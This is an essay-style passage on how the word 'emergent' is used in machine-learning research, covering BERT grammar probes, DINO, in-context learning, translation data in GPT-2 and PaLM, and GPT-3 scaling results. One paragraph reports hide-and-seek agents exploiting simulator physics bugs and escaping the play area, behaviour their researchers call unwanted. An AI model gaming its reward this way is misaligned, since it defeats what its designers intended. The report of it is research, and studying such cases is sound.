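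Discover's *The Coming Identity Crisis for AI*, a popular account of the report, describes the behaviour of these models as "emergent rather than designed", and infers that it is not always possible to know what they will do. This is close to the report's definition, but "designed" is broader than "explicitly constructed", since developers design a model's architecture, data and objective with certain behaviour in mind. A spam filter's behaviour is induced, for example, but few people would say that the filter is not designed to sort spam.

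Discover also applies the description to artificially intelligent behaviour in general. That is too broad, because AI includes programs with hand-written rules, but it is defensible for machine learning. It fits the report's history, in which emergence begins with machine learning in the 1990s, better than it fits the abstract, where emergent capabilities are new and result from scale.

Wladawsky-Berger explains emergence quite differently. He writes that it occurs when a very large system behaves in ways that nobody could have predicted from its individual components, because the behaviour arises from their complex interactions. This is the complex-systems idea with the added requirement of great size. He places it between the abstract's sentence about scale and the report's own definition, which he quotes, as though all three meant the same thing. But the spam filter, which is small and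 transparent, is emergent by the report's definition and not by his explanation.

His main example does not fit his explanation very well either. He writes that GPT-3's creators were surprised to find that it could write computer programs, then points out that the web pages it learned from contained many programs with descriptions of what they did. If that is the reason, the ability came largely from the data, and someone who had looked through it might have predicted the ability without knowing anything about how the network's components interact. The creators' surprise would then show only that nobody had looked, not that nobody could have known.

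Bommasani and Liang's October 2021 post from Stanford HAI did not clear up the confusion. It explains homogenization again but never uses the noun "emergence" or repeats the report's definition of it, although the report had given the two terms equal prominence. The phrase "surprising emergent capabilities" appears in a sentence about applying familiar techniques at very large scale, so a newcomer who read only the post would probably conclude that emergent capabilities are surprising ones that come from size.

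The post's description of foundation models as "bottom-up" fits the sense of "emergent" as induced rather than constructed. Bommasani and Liang contrast these models with "top-down" methods, such as causal networks and formal systems, in which people impose the structure. They expect the two to work together. A foundation model could quickly propose an answer for a slower, more analytic method to reason from. Such a system would be partly induced and partly constructed, which is easy to describe with the report's definition of "emergent" but hard to describe if the word means surprising.

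## The word in other machine-learning papers of 2020 and 2021

Machine-learning researchers who read the Stanford report in August 2021 had probably seen the word "emergent" before, quite possibly in the title of a paper. In such titles it usually meant that a network had learned something its training never directly rewarded. The network did not have to be especially large, and the people who found the property were mostly pleased about it.

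### Structure inside a network

Linguists describe the grammar of a sentence as a tree. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the words "the store was out of food" appear in a row, but the chef is the one without food. The tree shows this by placing "chef" close to "was" and "store" several steps away. For about 25 years, researchers had taught programs to draw such trees by training them on *treebanks*, collections of sentences that people had parsed by hand.

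In *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision*, Manning, Clark and colleagues (2020) showed that BERT and similar models learn major aspects of the trees that linguists use to describe the grammar of sentences. Some components of the models focus on particular grammatical relations, and others on which earlier phrase a pronoun refers to. BERT was trained only to fill in missing words, without being given these trees, and many linguists had thought that this kind of training could produce little more than statistics about which words go together.

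Much of the evidence comes from a method that Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, had published the year before. BERT represents each word of a sentence as a vector, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in the larger version). Hewitt and Manning define a distance between words i and j as

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two vectors and B is a matrix, which stretches and flattens the space of vectors in the same way for every sentence. They fit B on hand-parsed sentences so that d comes as close as possible to the number of steps between the two words in the tree. BERT's own parameters stay fixed. For a new sentence, they compute d for every pair of words and join the words up with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. If BERT's vectors contain the tree, these links should match the ones a linguist would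 draw.

About 82% of them did, for the larger BERT. Simply linking each word to the next one gets 49%.

Hewitt and Manning fitted B on trees, so B itself may have learned the grammar. To check, they ran the same procedure on a network with random weights that processed ordinary word vectors. This baseline reached 60%, mostly through simple departures from the word-to-word chain, so the remaining 22 or so points of BERT's score reflect what BERT had learned. The probe cannot show that BERT relies on the trees when it predicts a word. Krakauer and colleagues have a similar doubt about the board inside OthelloGPT.

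"Emergent" here means induced without being trained for. The result surprised people, but Hewitt and Manning had a precise hypothesis and built a tool to test it, so it was much less unexpected than a user's chance discovery would be. Size plays a small part, since the smaller BERT scored 80% and ELMo, an older type of network, scored 77%. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* (Huebner and Willits, 2018) uses the verb "emerge" for networks trained on 5 million words of speech to small children, far less than GPT-3's 300 billion tokens.

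The same usage had reached image models by April 2021. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained networks on photographs without labels, using a method they call DINO. The method takes two large crops and several small ones from each photograph. A "student" network receives every crop, and a "teacher" network of the same design receives only the large ones. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. Training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for another. The student therefore has to produce much the same output from a small crop showing a dog's ear as the teacher produces from a large crop showing most of the dog.

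These networks divide an image into small square patches and calculate how much *attention*, or weight, to give each patch when summarizing the image. Caron and colleagues kept the patches that together received 60% of the attention and compared the resulting shape with outlines that people had drawn around the objects. Their score is the area the two shapes share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If each shape covers 100 pixels and they share 60, the score is 60/140, or about 43%.

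| Training of the same small network | Overlap with human outlines |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0% |
| On labelled photographs | 27.3% |
| DINO, without labels | 45.9% |

A model trained on labels did little better than one with random weights. Caron and colleagues suggest this is because a label reduces a whole image to one category out of a few thousand, so much of its content never affects training.

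Caron and colleagues write that information about the layout of a scene "does not emerge as clearly" in networks trained with labels or in an older type of image network. They use "emerge" to compare training methods and network designs, whereas the scale-dependent meaning compares sizes. Their use is also more selective than the Stanford definition, under which what a network learns with labels is just as emergent as what it learns without them, because training produces both.

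"Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers" also reports how well DINO's networks could classify a photograph by finding the most similar ones in a labelled collection. The small network got 74.5% right. A network with four times as many parameters got 76.1%, while the small network with finer patches, and no extra parameters, got 78.3%. These figures show why it is worth distinguishing "emerging" from "appearing with scale", since a reader who equated the two would expect the larger network to gain the most.

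This use of the word continued after the abrupt meaning became common. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) examines where "semantic emergence" comes from in DINO and its successors, again by comparing parts of the training method.

### Tool use in a game of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) uses "emergent" for behaviour that anyone could have watched, unlike grammar trees and attention maps, which are hard to find without special tools. The OpenAI researchers had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in an area with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. Agents were also penalised for straying too far from the play area, but no reward depended on touching a box or a ramp.

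The agents trained by playing against each other, and their strategies went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together and locked them in place to make forts.
3. After another 75 million, seekers moved ramps up to the forts and jumped in.
4. Ten million games later, hiders began dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there before building.
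5. After 380 million games in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it, and rode it to the fort.
6. Hiders locked every box before building.

Each successful strategy changed the problem that the other team faced, which is what "autocurriculum" in the title refers to.

Baker and colleagues call all six stages emergent, but only the last two surprised them, because they had expected the contest to end at the fourth. The fifth depended on a quirk of the simulator that let an agent standing on a box and holding it move itself and the box without touching the ground. "Emergent" does not mean "unanticipated" here, since it also covers predictable behavior such as hiders running away.

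"Not trained for" fits better, but only loosely, because an objective can strongly encourage a behaviour that its designers never specified. The reward was not defined in terms of forts, but it favoured building them because a hider in a fort is out of sight. Similarly, knowing the grammar of a sentence presumably helps BERT guess a missing word, so its objective favours learning grammar.

Baker and colleagues also write that scale "plays a critical role", by which they mainly mean batch size, the amount of recorded play used for each adjustment of the network. The agents reached the fourth stage in 34 hours with batches of 64,000 pieces of play, and runs with batches of 16,000 or fewer never did. The network had 1.6 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as GPT-3. The tool use depended on scale in that it required a great deal of training, but it did not require a large model.

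The stages replaced one another fairly distinctly, and Baker and colleagues call the changes in strategy "phase shifts". These shifts happened during the training of a single set of agents. In that respect they are closer to delayed generalization, in which a network memorizes its examples and much later starts to get new ones right, than to "emergence" in the sense of an abrupt change, which spread from 2022. That sense came from comparing finished models of different sizes.

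The tool use was also narrower than the title suggests. Baker and colleagues compared the trained agents on five new tasks with agents trained from scratch and agents that had first trained by exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did better than both groups on three tasks. On one of the other two, building a shelter around an object, they learned slightly more slowly than the agents trained from scratch, even though they had built forts for hundreds of millions of games.

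Of these papers, Baker and colleagues' comes closest to treating emergent behaviour as a problem. Some hiders learned to leave the play area behind a shield of boxes, and agents exploited small errors in the simulated physics. Baker and colleagues call such behaviours unwanted and want to find ways to design environments that prevent them. Their practical concern is that the reward did not quite capture what they wanted, which applies to small systems as much as large ones.

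### In-context learning in a small model

Three months after the Stanford report, Percy Liang, who had led its framing, co-wrote *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021). Xie, Liang and colleagues ask what about ordinary text lets in-context learning emerge in a model trained only to predict the next token.

Xie and colleagues explain in-context learning by the coherence of documents. A short biography on Wikipedia tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that works out what kind of document it is reading will predict the rest better, so it learns to do this during pretraining. Xie and colleagues call the kind of document a *concept*, written θ. When a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was", the model can infer the concept that the examples share and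 continue with "Polish".

In symbols, the prediction is an average over concepts, each weighted by how probable it is given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | θ, prompt) × p(θ | prompt)

Bayes' rule weights each concept in proportion to p(θ) × p(prompt | θ), which is how common the concept was in pretraining times how likely the prompt is under that concept.

Suppose there are only two concepts, biographies that start with nationality and biographies that start with occupation, and that they are equally common. Suppose also that each example in the prompt is ten times as probable under the first as under the second. The odds in favour of nationality are then 10 to 1 after one example and 100 to 1 after two, so by the time the prompt reaches "Marie Curie was", nearly all the probability is on nationality.

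Prompts do not look like the documents in pretraining. No biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such a jump might count against the right concept. If each example multiplied the odds of the right concept by ten and each jump divided them by three, the odds would still improve by a factor of 10/3 per example. If each jump divided them by twenty, they would get worse. Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the model gives the best possible answer as long as the evidence within each example outweighs the error from the jumps. Longer examples contain more evidence. Concepts that are too alike to tell apart make similar predictions, so confusing them does little harm.

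The proof assumes that the model has matched the pretraining text perfectly, and that the text comes from a *hidden Markov model*, a random process whose probabilities depend on the concept. To see whether real networks behave similarly, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts and trained small networks on it. The networks were more accurate when the prompt contained more examples or longer ones. In-context learning failed when the pretraining text came from a single concept, when its tokens followed one another at random, or when the prompt used a concept that was not in the pretraining text.

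The last failure bears on a question that Brown and colleagues left open, whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the prompt or only recognizes tasks it learned in training. The networks in this experiment could only recognize tasks they had learned in training. If GPT-3 works the same way, its in-context learning is less new than it looks. But ordinary text contains far more than five concepts, and GPT-3 may combine them in ways that these networks could not.

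Whether large models work this way is unsettled. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation and lists several later ones. But *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a 2024 finding that language models break a rule that any Bayesian learner must follow when the order of the data carries no information.

Xie and colleagues use "emerge" mainly for abilities that a model was not trained to have. They contrast in-context learning with *meta-learning*, in which developers deliberately train a system to learn from examples. They also report that accuracy rose "steadily" with size, from 60% for a network of 4 layers to 81% for 12 layers and 85% for 16. The gain from 12 to 16 layers is within the margin of error and disappeared with a larger vocabulary, but nothing suggests a jump. The 12-layer and 16-layer networks predicted the artificial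 text equally well, so if the gain between them is real, a developer who looked only at the loss would have missed it.

The experiment is most relevant to the Stanford report's claim that "scale is needed to even ask the right questions". The largest of these networks had 115 million parameters, slightly fewer than the smallest version of GPT-3, but Xie and colleagues could still study whether the order of the examples in a prompt affects the answers. They tested sets of four examples in all 24 possible orders, and accuracy differed by 10 to 40 points between orders of the same examples, much as it does in GPT-3.

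They explain that the artificial language is so simple that even a small network is large relative to it. The result therefore doesn't show that a small model could learn to do this from ordinary text, and the report's observation that only large models had done so still held. But the result weakens the inference from that observation that research requires large models. Academics could study the phenomenon in a small model if they were willing to use an artificial language and then check their conclusions on a large model that someone else had trained.

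### Two surveys of harm

Two 2021 surveys of the risks of language models use the word little or not at all. One, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, February 2021), summarizes an October 2020 meeting about GPT-3. Tamkin later wrote the Stanford report's section on training. "Emergent" does not appear in the summary. The verb "emerge" appears once in a relevant sense, where participants find it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities "emerge merely from scaling" the model and its data. This is the scale-dependent meaning. Nearby, one participant compares the growth of abilities with scale to a law of physics because it is so predictable.

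Their main reason for caution is that GPT-3 accepts any text as input, which makes it impossible to anticipate everything it might do. Open-ended input isn't enough by itself to support this conclusion. A pocket calculator accepts more sums than anyone could check, yet people can anticipate its answers because they know the rule it follows. Nobody wrote the rule GPT-3 follows, and nobody can read it from the parameters. The argument therefore also depends on GPT-3's behaviour being induced and opaque. It would hold equally well if GPT-3's abilities had grown gradually and its developers had expected every one they had seen.

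The summary's other concerns have even less to do with emergence. Participants disagreed about whether producing disinformation with GPT-3 would be cheaper than paying people to write it. The answer depends on how fluent the model is and what it costs to run. Participants discussed bias as a problem of the training data and how people use the model. One pointed out that bias is hard to remove from a general-purpose model's training data, because whether an output is harmful depends on how it is used.

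*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, December 2021), written mostly by DeepMind researchers, describes 21 risks in six areas, from discrimination to environmental costs. It sets out the list and its scope without calling anything emergent, and discusses where each harm originates. A model may reveal someone's private details because they were in its training text, so developers can remove such details before training. It may state falsehoods partly because learning which words are likely is a poor way to learn which statements are true. Other harms come from malicious users, or from product designers who make a chatbot seem human.

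None of this requires a large model, and Weidinger and colleagues note that several of the risks also apply to smaller ones. The harms that come from training text do involve induced behaviour, in the mild sense that nobody wrote a rule telling the model to insult anyone. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues among earlier accounts of the risks, and that paper also pays close attention to training data. Tracing harms to their origins gives developers something definite to do, which calling them emergent does not.

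Weidinger and colleagues list only harms that people have observed or foreseen, so their list misses any that nobody has thought of. They accept that some risks will become visible only with time and that the list will need updating. They also deliberately leave out risks that depend on capabilities several years away. In the same year, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues urged researchers to prepare for such capabilities.

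## Abilities a model was "not trained for" and what its training data contained

Weidinger and colleagues traced many harms back to the text that a model had learned from. Researchers can trace abilities back in the same way, and the attempt shows that "not trained for" has at least three readings:

- *Not aimed at*: the developers did not choose the training objective in order to produce the ability.
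- *Not labelled*: the developers did not supply examples of the task with the correct answers marked.
- *Not in the data*: no example of the task occurs anywhere in the training text, even by accident.

A language model trained only to predict the next word may still train on examples of translation. A cookery page with the phrase "pommes de terre (potatoes)", for instance, contains one, even if nobody labelled it as translation. The model's developers can truthfully say that they neither aimed at translation nor supplied labelled examples of it, but not that the data contained no examples.

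### What outsiders could know about GPT-3

Bommasani and colleagues write that nobody "specifically trained" GPT-3 for in-context learning. This most naturally means that OpenAI neither aimed to teach the ability nor used labeled examples to do so. OpenAI's published account supports both claims. It trained GPT-3 to predict the next token, and Brown and colleagues tested the model without fine-tuning it on any task.

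Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-3's training data contained examples of a given task. Brown and colleagues name five datasets and give the size and share of the training mix for each. They describe two of these, Books1 and Books2, which total 67 billion tokens, only as collections of books from the internet. Common Crawl is public, but OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of it down to 570 gigabytes and trained on less than half of that. To check whether GPT-3 was trained on a particular page, an outsider would have needed the filtered collection and a record of which parts the training run had reached. Bommasani and colleagues complain about this loss of access and note that OpenAI had not released even GPT-2's dataset.

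OpenAI could search GPT-3's training data, and Brown and colleagues did so because they worried that the model might have read the questions in the tests they planned to give it. They tried to remove the overlaps, but a bug left some in place, and retraining would have cost too much. They conclude that the effect on most scores was minimal. Where they thought overlap might be inflating a result, they marked the result or left it out. They also skipped several older tests because the training data contained all or much of their text.

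A search for copied test questions does not show whether the data contains other examples of the same task. Radford and colleagues checked GPT-2's data for runs of eight tokens that also occurred in a test. This would catch a test sentence copied onto a web page, but it would miss other French sentences with English translations beside them. Brown and colleagues also invented some tasks that they thought "unlikely to be directly contained in the training set". Their expectation is reasonable for an invented puzzle, but a model could learn the skill from pages that do not contain the same puzzle.

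### How predicting the next word can train a task

The line between aiming at a task and merely having examples of it is less sharp than it looks, because next-word prediction rewards whatever the text demonstrates. Take a line of text in which an English sentence e comes before its French translation f. The model's loss on the whole line is

−log p(e, f) = −log p(e) − log p(f | e)

The last term is the loss on the French sentence given the English one. Developers minimize the same loss when they train a translation system. Radford and colleagues note that, in general, the objective for a specific task is the language-modelling objective evaluated on only part of the text. A model that predicted the text as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible wherever the text contained translations. Real models fall well short of this. In Radford and colleagues' early experiments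 with a simplified setup, models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI speculated that a large enough model would learn the tasks that people demonstrate in ordinary writing, because this would help it predict the writing. They wanted GPT-2's dataset to be as large and varied as possible so that it would contain many such demonstrations. They were therefore aiming at tasks in general, though they did not single out translation or any other task. GPT-3's training followed much the same approach, so "not aimed at" is true of its particular abilities but somewhat misleading about the project.

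### Stray French in GPT-2's English data

OpenAI had removed non-English web pages from GPT-2's training data, so the model should have been poor at translation. Radford and colleagues tested it with prompts containing several pairs of the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

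GPT-2 scored 5 when translating English into French, slightly worse than swapping each word for its equivalent in a bilingual word list. It scored 11.5 from French into English, beating several systems that had learned without translated examples, though the best of those reached 33.5. Radford and colleagues attribute the better score to GPT-2's strong model of English, which helps it write a plausible English sentence once it has part of the meaning.

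GPT-2's developers were surprised that it could translate between English and French at all, so they ran a language detector over its training data. They found 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. Earlier researchers who trained translation systems without translated examples had typically used about 500 times as much French. Some of the French in GPT-2's training data had English beside it. On one page, the patent notice "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" is translated as "Patented without government warranty". On another, a man called Burr says he hates the word "perfume" but finds the French "parfum" somewhat better.

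GPT-2's ability to translate between English and French surprised its developers because they had tried to exclude non-English text from its training data, but the data still contained examples of translation. Radford and colleagues did not train a second model without these examples, so they did not show that the examples produced the ability. English and French share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary, so GPT-2 may have learned some of its French from English text.

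OpenAI widened GPT-3's training data to include more text in languages other than English. About 7% of the data was not in English, according to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the risks of ever larger language models. In 2021 there was good reason to think that the training data contained many translations, but nobody had published a count.

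### Thirty million translation pairs in PaLM

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) counted the translation examples in the training data of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. PaLM translated well, although nobody had deliberately included translation examples in its data. The paper uses the term *incidental bilingualism* for text in two languages that ends up in a model's training data by accident. Briakou and colleagues searched PaLM's data for such text in three steps.

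1. A program guessed the language of every token. It flagged a passage as bilingual if the passage had a long enough unbroken run in each of two languages, one of them English.
2. The researchers read 100 of the English–French passages. In 55, the two languages had nothing to do with each other as translations. Some of these cited a French book title, for example. Another 20 contained translations, 20 contained looser matches such as summaries and paraphrases, and 5 were errors.
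3. A second program split the bilingual passages into sentences and represented each sentence as a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings had similar vectors whatever their language. It then matched each sentence in the less common language to the closest sentence in the other, and kept the pair if the two were close enough.

About 1.4% of PaLM's training passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. That 0.34% contains more than 30 million translation pairs across 44 languages, from thousands for the rarest language to over a million for the most common ones. The true number is higher, since the search covered only whole sentences in these languages paired with English.

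Automatic matching can produce many bad pairs, so Briakou and colleagues tested them by training an ordinary translation system on them. The system scored 37.3 BLEU when trained on 3.3 million French–English pairs from PaLM's data, and 38.1 when trained on the same number from a standard translation dataset. PaLM's training data in effect contained a respectable translation dataset, scattered through web pages, books and conversations.

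The way people had labeled these translations also affected how well PaLM responded to prompts. Researchers usually ask a language model to translate by writing each language's English name followed by a colon, as in "French:", which was one of the most frequent labels in the data. Writers had also used the language's own name, as in "Français:". When Briakou and colleagues used that form in prompts without solved examples, translation out of English improved by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale that compares sequences of characters, mostly because PaLM answered in the right language more often. With five examples in the prompt, the choice of label made almost no difference.

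### Removing the translations

Finding examples of a task in the data does not prove that the model learned the task from them. Briakou and colleagues tested this by training new models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on samples of PaLM's data. In one version, they replaced the passages containing translations, which made up 0.5% of the training text, with other bilingual text. The table gives average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

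| Parameters | Solved examples in the prompt | All data | Translations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | None | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion | Five | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion | None | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion | Five | 30.4 | 27.4 |

Without the translations, the smaller model lost 59% of its score when the prompt contained no examples and 40% when it contained five. The larger model lost only 7 to 10%.

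Briakou and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of weak evidence, such as a page with French and English text on the same subject, or words that two languages spell alike. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on data with nearly everything not in English removed. It still scored 17.3 when translating from the same four languages into English with no examples in the prompt. It could do this only for languages in the Latin alphabet, which fits the idea that it was using similarities to English. Some non-English text also remained in the data, because language-detection programs make mistakes and the researchers aimed to remove most of each kind of text, not all of it.

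Briakou and colleagues point out that PaLM had seen translations in every language they studied, so it never had to translate a language without having seen any examples. This suggests that its ability to translate had some basis in its training data. But the 8-billion-parameter model still translated fairly well after most of the translations were removed from its training data, which is evidence against the idea that a model can translate only because it has read translations. It is unclear how far this extends, because Briakou and colleagues compared only two sizes, the larger model was probably undertrained, and they did not repeat the experiment with PaLM itself.

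They also found a correlation of 0.94 between the amount of text in a language and the number of passages with translations. Anyone who knew how much Thai was in PaLM's data could therefore have roughly estimated how many passages translated between Thai and English. Translation is a clear case of what Krakauer and colleagues call "knowledge-in", where the complexity comes from what the system absorbs.

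### Four meanings and a demand for evidence

Three months after Briakou and colleagues' study appeared, Anna Rogers and Sasha Luccioni asked for much stronger evidence before anyone claimed that an ability had not come from the data. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, find four meanings of "emergent" in research on language models:

- a property that a model has although nobody explicitly trained it to have it;
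- a property that a model learned from its pretraining data;
- a property that larger models have and smaller ones lack;
- a property of this last kind that also arrives sharply and at an unpredictable size.

Rogers and Luccioni cite the Stanford report for the "not trained for" meaning of emergence, quoting its sentence about in-context learning in GPT-3. But the report's definition is closer to "learned from its pretraining data", because behaviour induced by training is learned. Rogers and Luccioni call these two meanings opposites and suggest the term "learned properties" for the second. If they are right, the report's definition contradicts its best-known example.

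The Stanford sentence contradicts its definition only if "not trained for" means that the data contained no examples of the ability, because a model can't learn an ability from examples it never saw. If the phrase means only that nobody set out to train the ability, the sentence is consistent with the definition. GPT-2's French, for example, seems to have been both untrained in this sense and learned from examples.

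Rogers and Luccioni also connect training data to the scale-dependent meaning of emergence. If a small model and a large one both train on text that resembles a test, the large one will probably do better because it has more capacity to learn that text. Ordinary learning would then be enough to explain the difference. Rogers and Luccioni separately dispute the evidence that abilities arrive suddenly.

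They think the claim that a model was not trained for an ability can mean either that its training data contained nothing relevant or that it contained relevant material the developers were unaware of. In the second case, they write, training a language model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". Their example is ChatGPT, which produces plausible but often illegal chess moves, as one would expect from a model trained on the many records of chess games online.

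Rogers and Luccioni argue that the stronger claim, that the data contained nothing relevant, requires proof that no training text could have been the basis for what the model does. Outsiders cannot prove this when the data is secret, and it is hard to prove even for open models because there is no established method for comparing a test with the data beyond looking for exact matches. Newly written test questions do not solve the problem, because they may closely resemble something already online or in private data. For example, until spring 2023 OpenAI could by default train on what researchers typed into its interface, including their trickiest test cases. Rogers and Luccioni say they know of no evidence for emergent abilities in this sense, and they cite evidence to the contrary, such as a finding that ChatGPT and GPT-4 do better on older tests than on new ones.

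They are right that anyone who claims an ability did not come from the training data should have examined that data. But their standard may be impossible to meet. The web contains typing errors, badly scanned books and word puzzles, any of which "could have been the basis" for GPT-3's skill at removing stray punctuation from words. If loosely related text is enough to disqualify an ability, no ability will ever pass, and the claim that an ability did not come from the data becomes untestable.

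Removal experiments avoid the need to prove that the training data contained no examples of a task. A researcher removes the relevant examples she can find and measures how much of the ability remains. Rogers and Luccioni say the field lacks even a methodology for relating evidence in the training text to a particular output. Briakou and colleagues supply part of one for translation, but their method requires deciding in advance what counts as an example of the task, which is easy for translation and much harder for a task like reasoning.

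### Human choices behind emergent abilities

There is also an ethical objection to calling abilities emergent. The sentence "the ability emerged" mentions no people, so a reader may conclude that nobody is responsible for what the model does, even though people chose the objective and the data. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected pages linked in Reddit posts that had earned at least three points from other users. Radford and colleagues took this as a rough sign that people had found a page interesting, educational or just funny. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept the Common Crawl pages that most resembled text it already considered good. It also sampled more often from the datasets it rated more highly, so a Wikipedia passage came up nearly eight times as often as one from Common Crawl.

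Bender and colleagues point out that web text over-represents young people and people in developed countries, because access to the internet is uneven, and that filtering then tends to keep the views of those who already dominate the discussion. Developers who collect more text than they can document incur what Bender and colleagues call *documentation debt* and end up with "unfathomable training data". They recommend budgeting for the selection and documentation of data from the start of a project, and making datasets no larger than their makers can document. Their complaint is about data, not the word "emergent", but it is the main support for the objection, because an ability can seem to come from nowhere when developers have not recorded what was in the training data.

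Bommasani and colleagues state in section 1.2 of their report that "all data is created by people" and that every piece of data has an owner and was made for some purpose. They add that no dataset is simply natural, because even the most permissive web crawl requires selection and filtering, and that AI researchers undervalue this work. Their diagram of how a model comes into use puts people at both ends. Radford and colleagues also acknowledged the people behind their data in 2019, when they thanked everyone who wrote the text, shared the links and upvoted them.

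The reply shows that the report does not deny human responsibility, but a reader could still miss this, because neither the abstract nor the passages that define emergence and argue from it mention who chose the data. The definition is compatible with holding people responsible. If a company in Cardiff had a spam filter that blocked every message in Welsh because all the legitimate mail in its training set was in English, the behaviour would be emergent as the report defines it, since nobody wrote a rule against Welsh. The company could still be held responsible, because it chose the mail and could have checked it.

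Responsibility is harder to assign if an ability has no basis in the training data, because the developers could not have found it by looking there. They would still have chosen to train and release the model. Rogers and Luccioni's demand for evidence has a practical use here, because a company that says it could not have known about an ability should be able to show what its data contained.

How much documentation a dataset needs depends on what people want to find out. Briakou and colleagues used programs to search 780 billion tokens, so a dataset can be too large to read without being unfathomable. But they were looking only for translations, which they could describe in advance.

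The same search would not have shown them what a model could learn from the data about making poisons or writing insults. Somebody would have had to think of those questions separately.

Knowing what the data contains may also give developers less control as models grow. Removing half a percent of the text severely damaged translation in the 1-billion-parameter model but did little damage in the 8-billion-parameter one. If harmful abilities behave the same way, a developer who filters out every example she can find may still end up with a large model that has the ability.

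## New behaviour from greater scale and the later claim of sudden abilities

Two months after the Stanford report appeared, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt proposed a different definition of emergence. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), he defines it as the idea that "qualitative changes in behavior arise from varying a quantitative parameter". He agrees with the report that emergence and homogenization are the two most important themes in the subject, but he thinks the report's definition, behaviour "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", better fits self-organizing systems, whose parts fall into order without anyone directing them. He writes that such systems tend to produce emergent behaviour.

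Steinhardt's simplest example is melting ice. Warming a block of ice from −10 °C to −1 °C leaves it solid, but warming it by another two degrees turns it into water, so a gradual rise in temperature produces a change in kind. Melting ice is not emergent under the report's definition because ice learns nothing from data. A spam filter that learned its weights from labelled mail is emergent under the report's definition, but under Steinhardt's it is emergent only if its behaviour changes in kind when something about it increases.

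A researcher can apply the report's definition to a single system if she has a record of what people built into it, but to apply Steinhardt's she needs to observe the system at several values of some quantity.

### "More Is Different"

Steinhardt takes "More Is Different" from the title of a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson argued against the "constructionist" belief that anyone who knew the laws of elementary particles could work upwards from them to everything else. He held that nobody can understand a large collection of particles by simply extrapolating from the properties of a few, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives life as an example of such a property. Biologists study life as a property of matter that physics and chemistry also describe,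 but nobody finds it by examining single molecules.

Anderson was writing about what scientists need in order to understand a system. Krakauer and colleagues take "different" to mean the compact new description they require for emergence, as when economists predict recessions from unemployment and interest rates without following every worker. Steinhardt keeps the idea of "more", but counts any change in kind in what a system does as "different". His version is easier to apply to language models, since a researcher can test a model's behaviour without a theory of how it works inside. It also requires less, because a model could start to add correctly without anyone finding a simpler description of how it does so.

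Neither Anderson's nor Steinhardt's idea of emergence requires a sudden change. Steinhardt pairs emergence with *phase transitions*, such as melting, and writes that "while not always the case, emergent behavior often quickly manifests at some threshold". Emergence can also happen without a phase transition, as when a liquid turns into gas without a jump in density.

One of Steinhardt's own machine learning examples was also fairly gradual. He finds the first hint of few-shot learning in a 2018 paper by Radford and colleagues and calls the ability ubiquitous three years later. That is fast for a field of science, but the change took place over several generations of models rather than suddenly between two.

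### GPT-3's arithmetic at eight sizes

Steinhardt's more striking example is arithmetic, which he says emerged in GPT-3 from "only a 30x increase in model size". The evidence comes from Brown and colleagues, who tested all eight versions of the model on 2,000 problems of each type and counted only exact answers as correct. The table shows their results for two-digit addition, with 50 solved examples in the prompt, and for a word puzzle, with 100. In the puzzle, the model had to unscramble words whose letters had been cycled, for example turning "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably".

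| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Cycled letters |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 9.3% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 16.7% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 21.9% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 27.7% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 37.9% |

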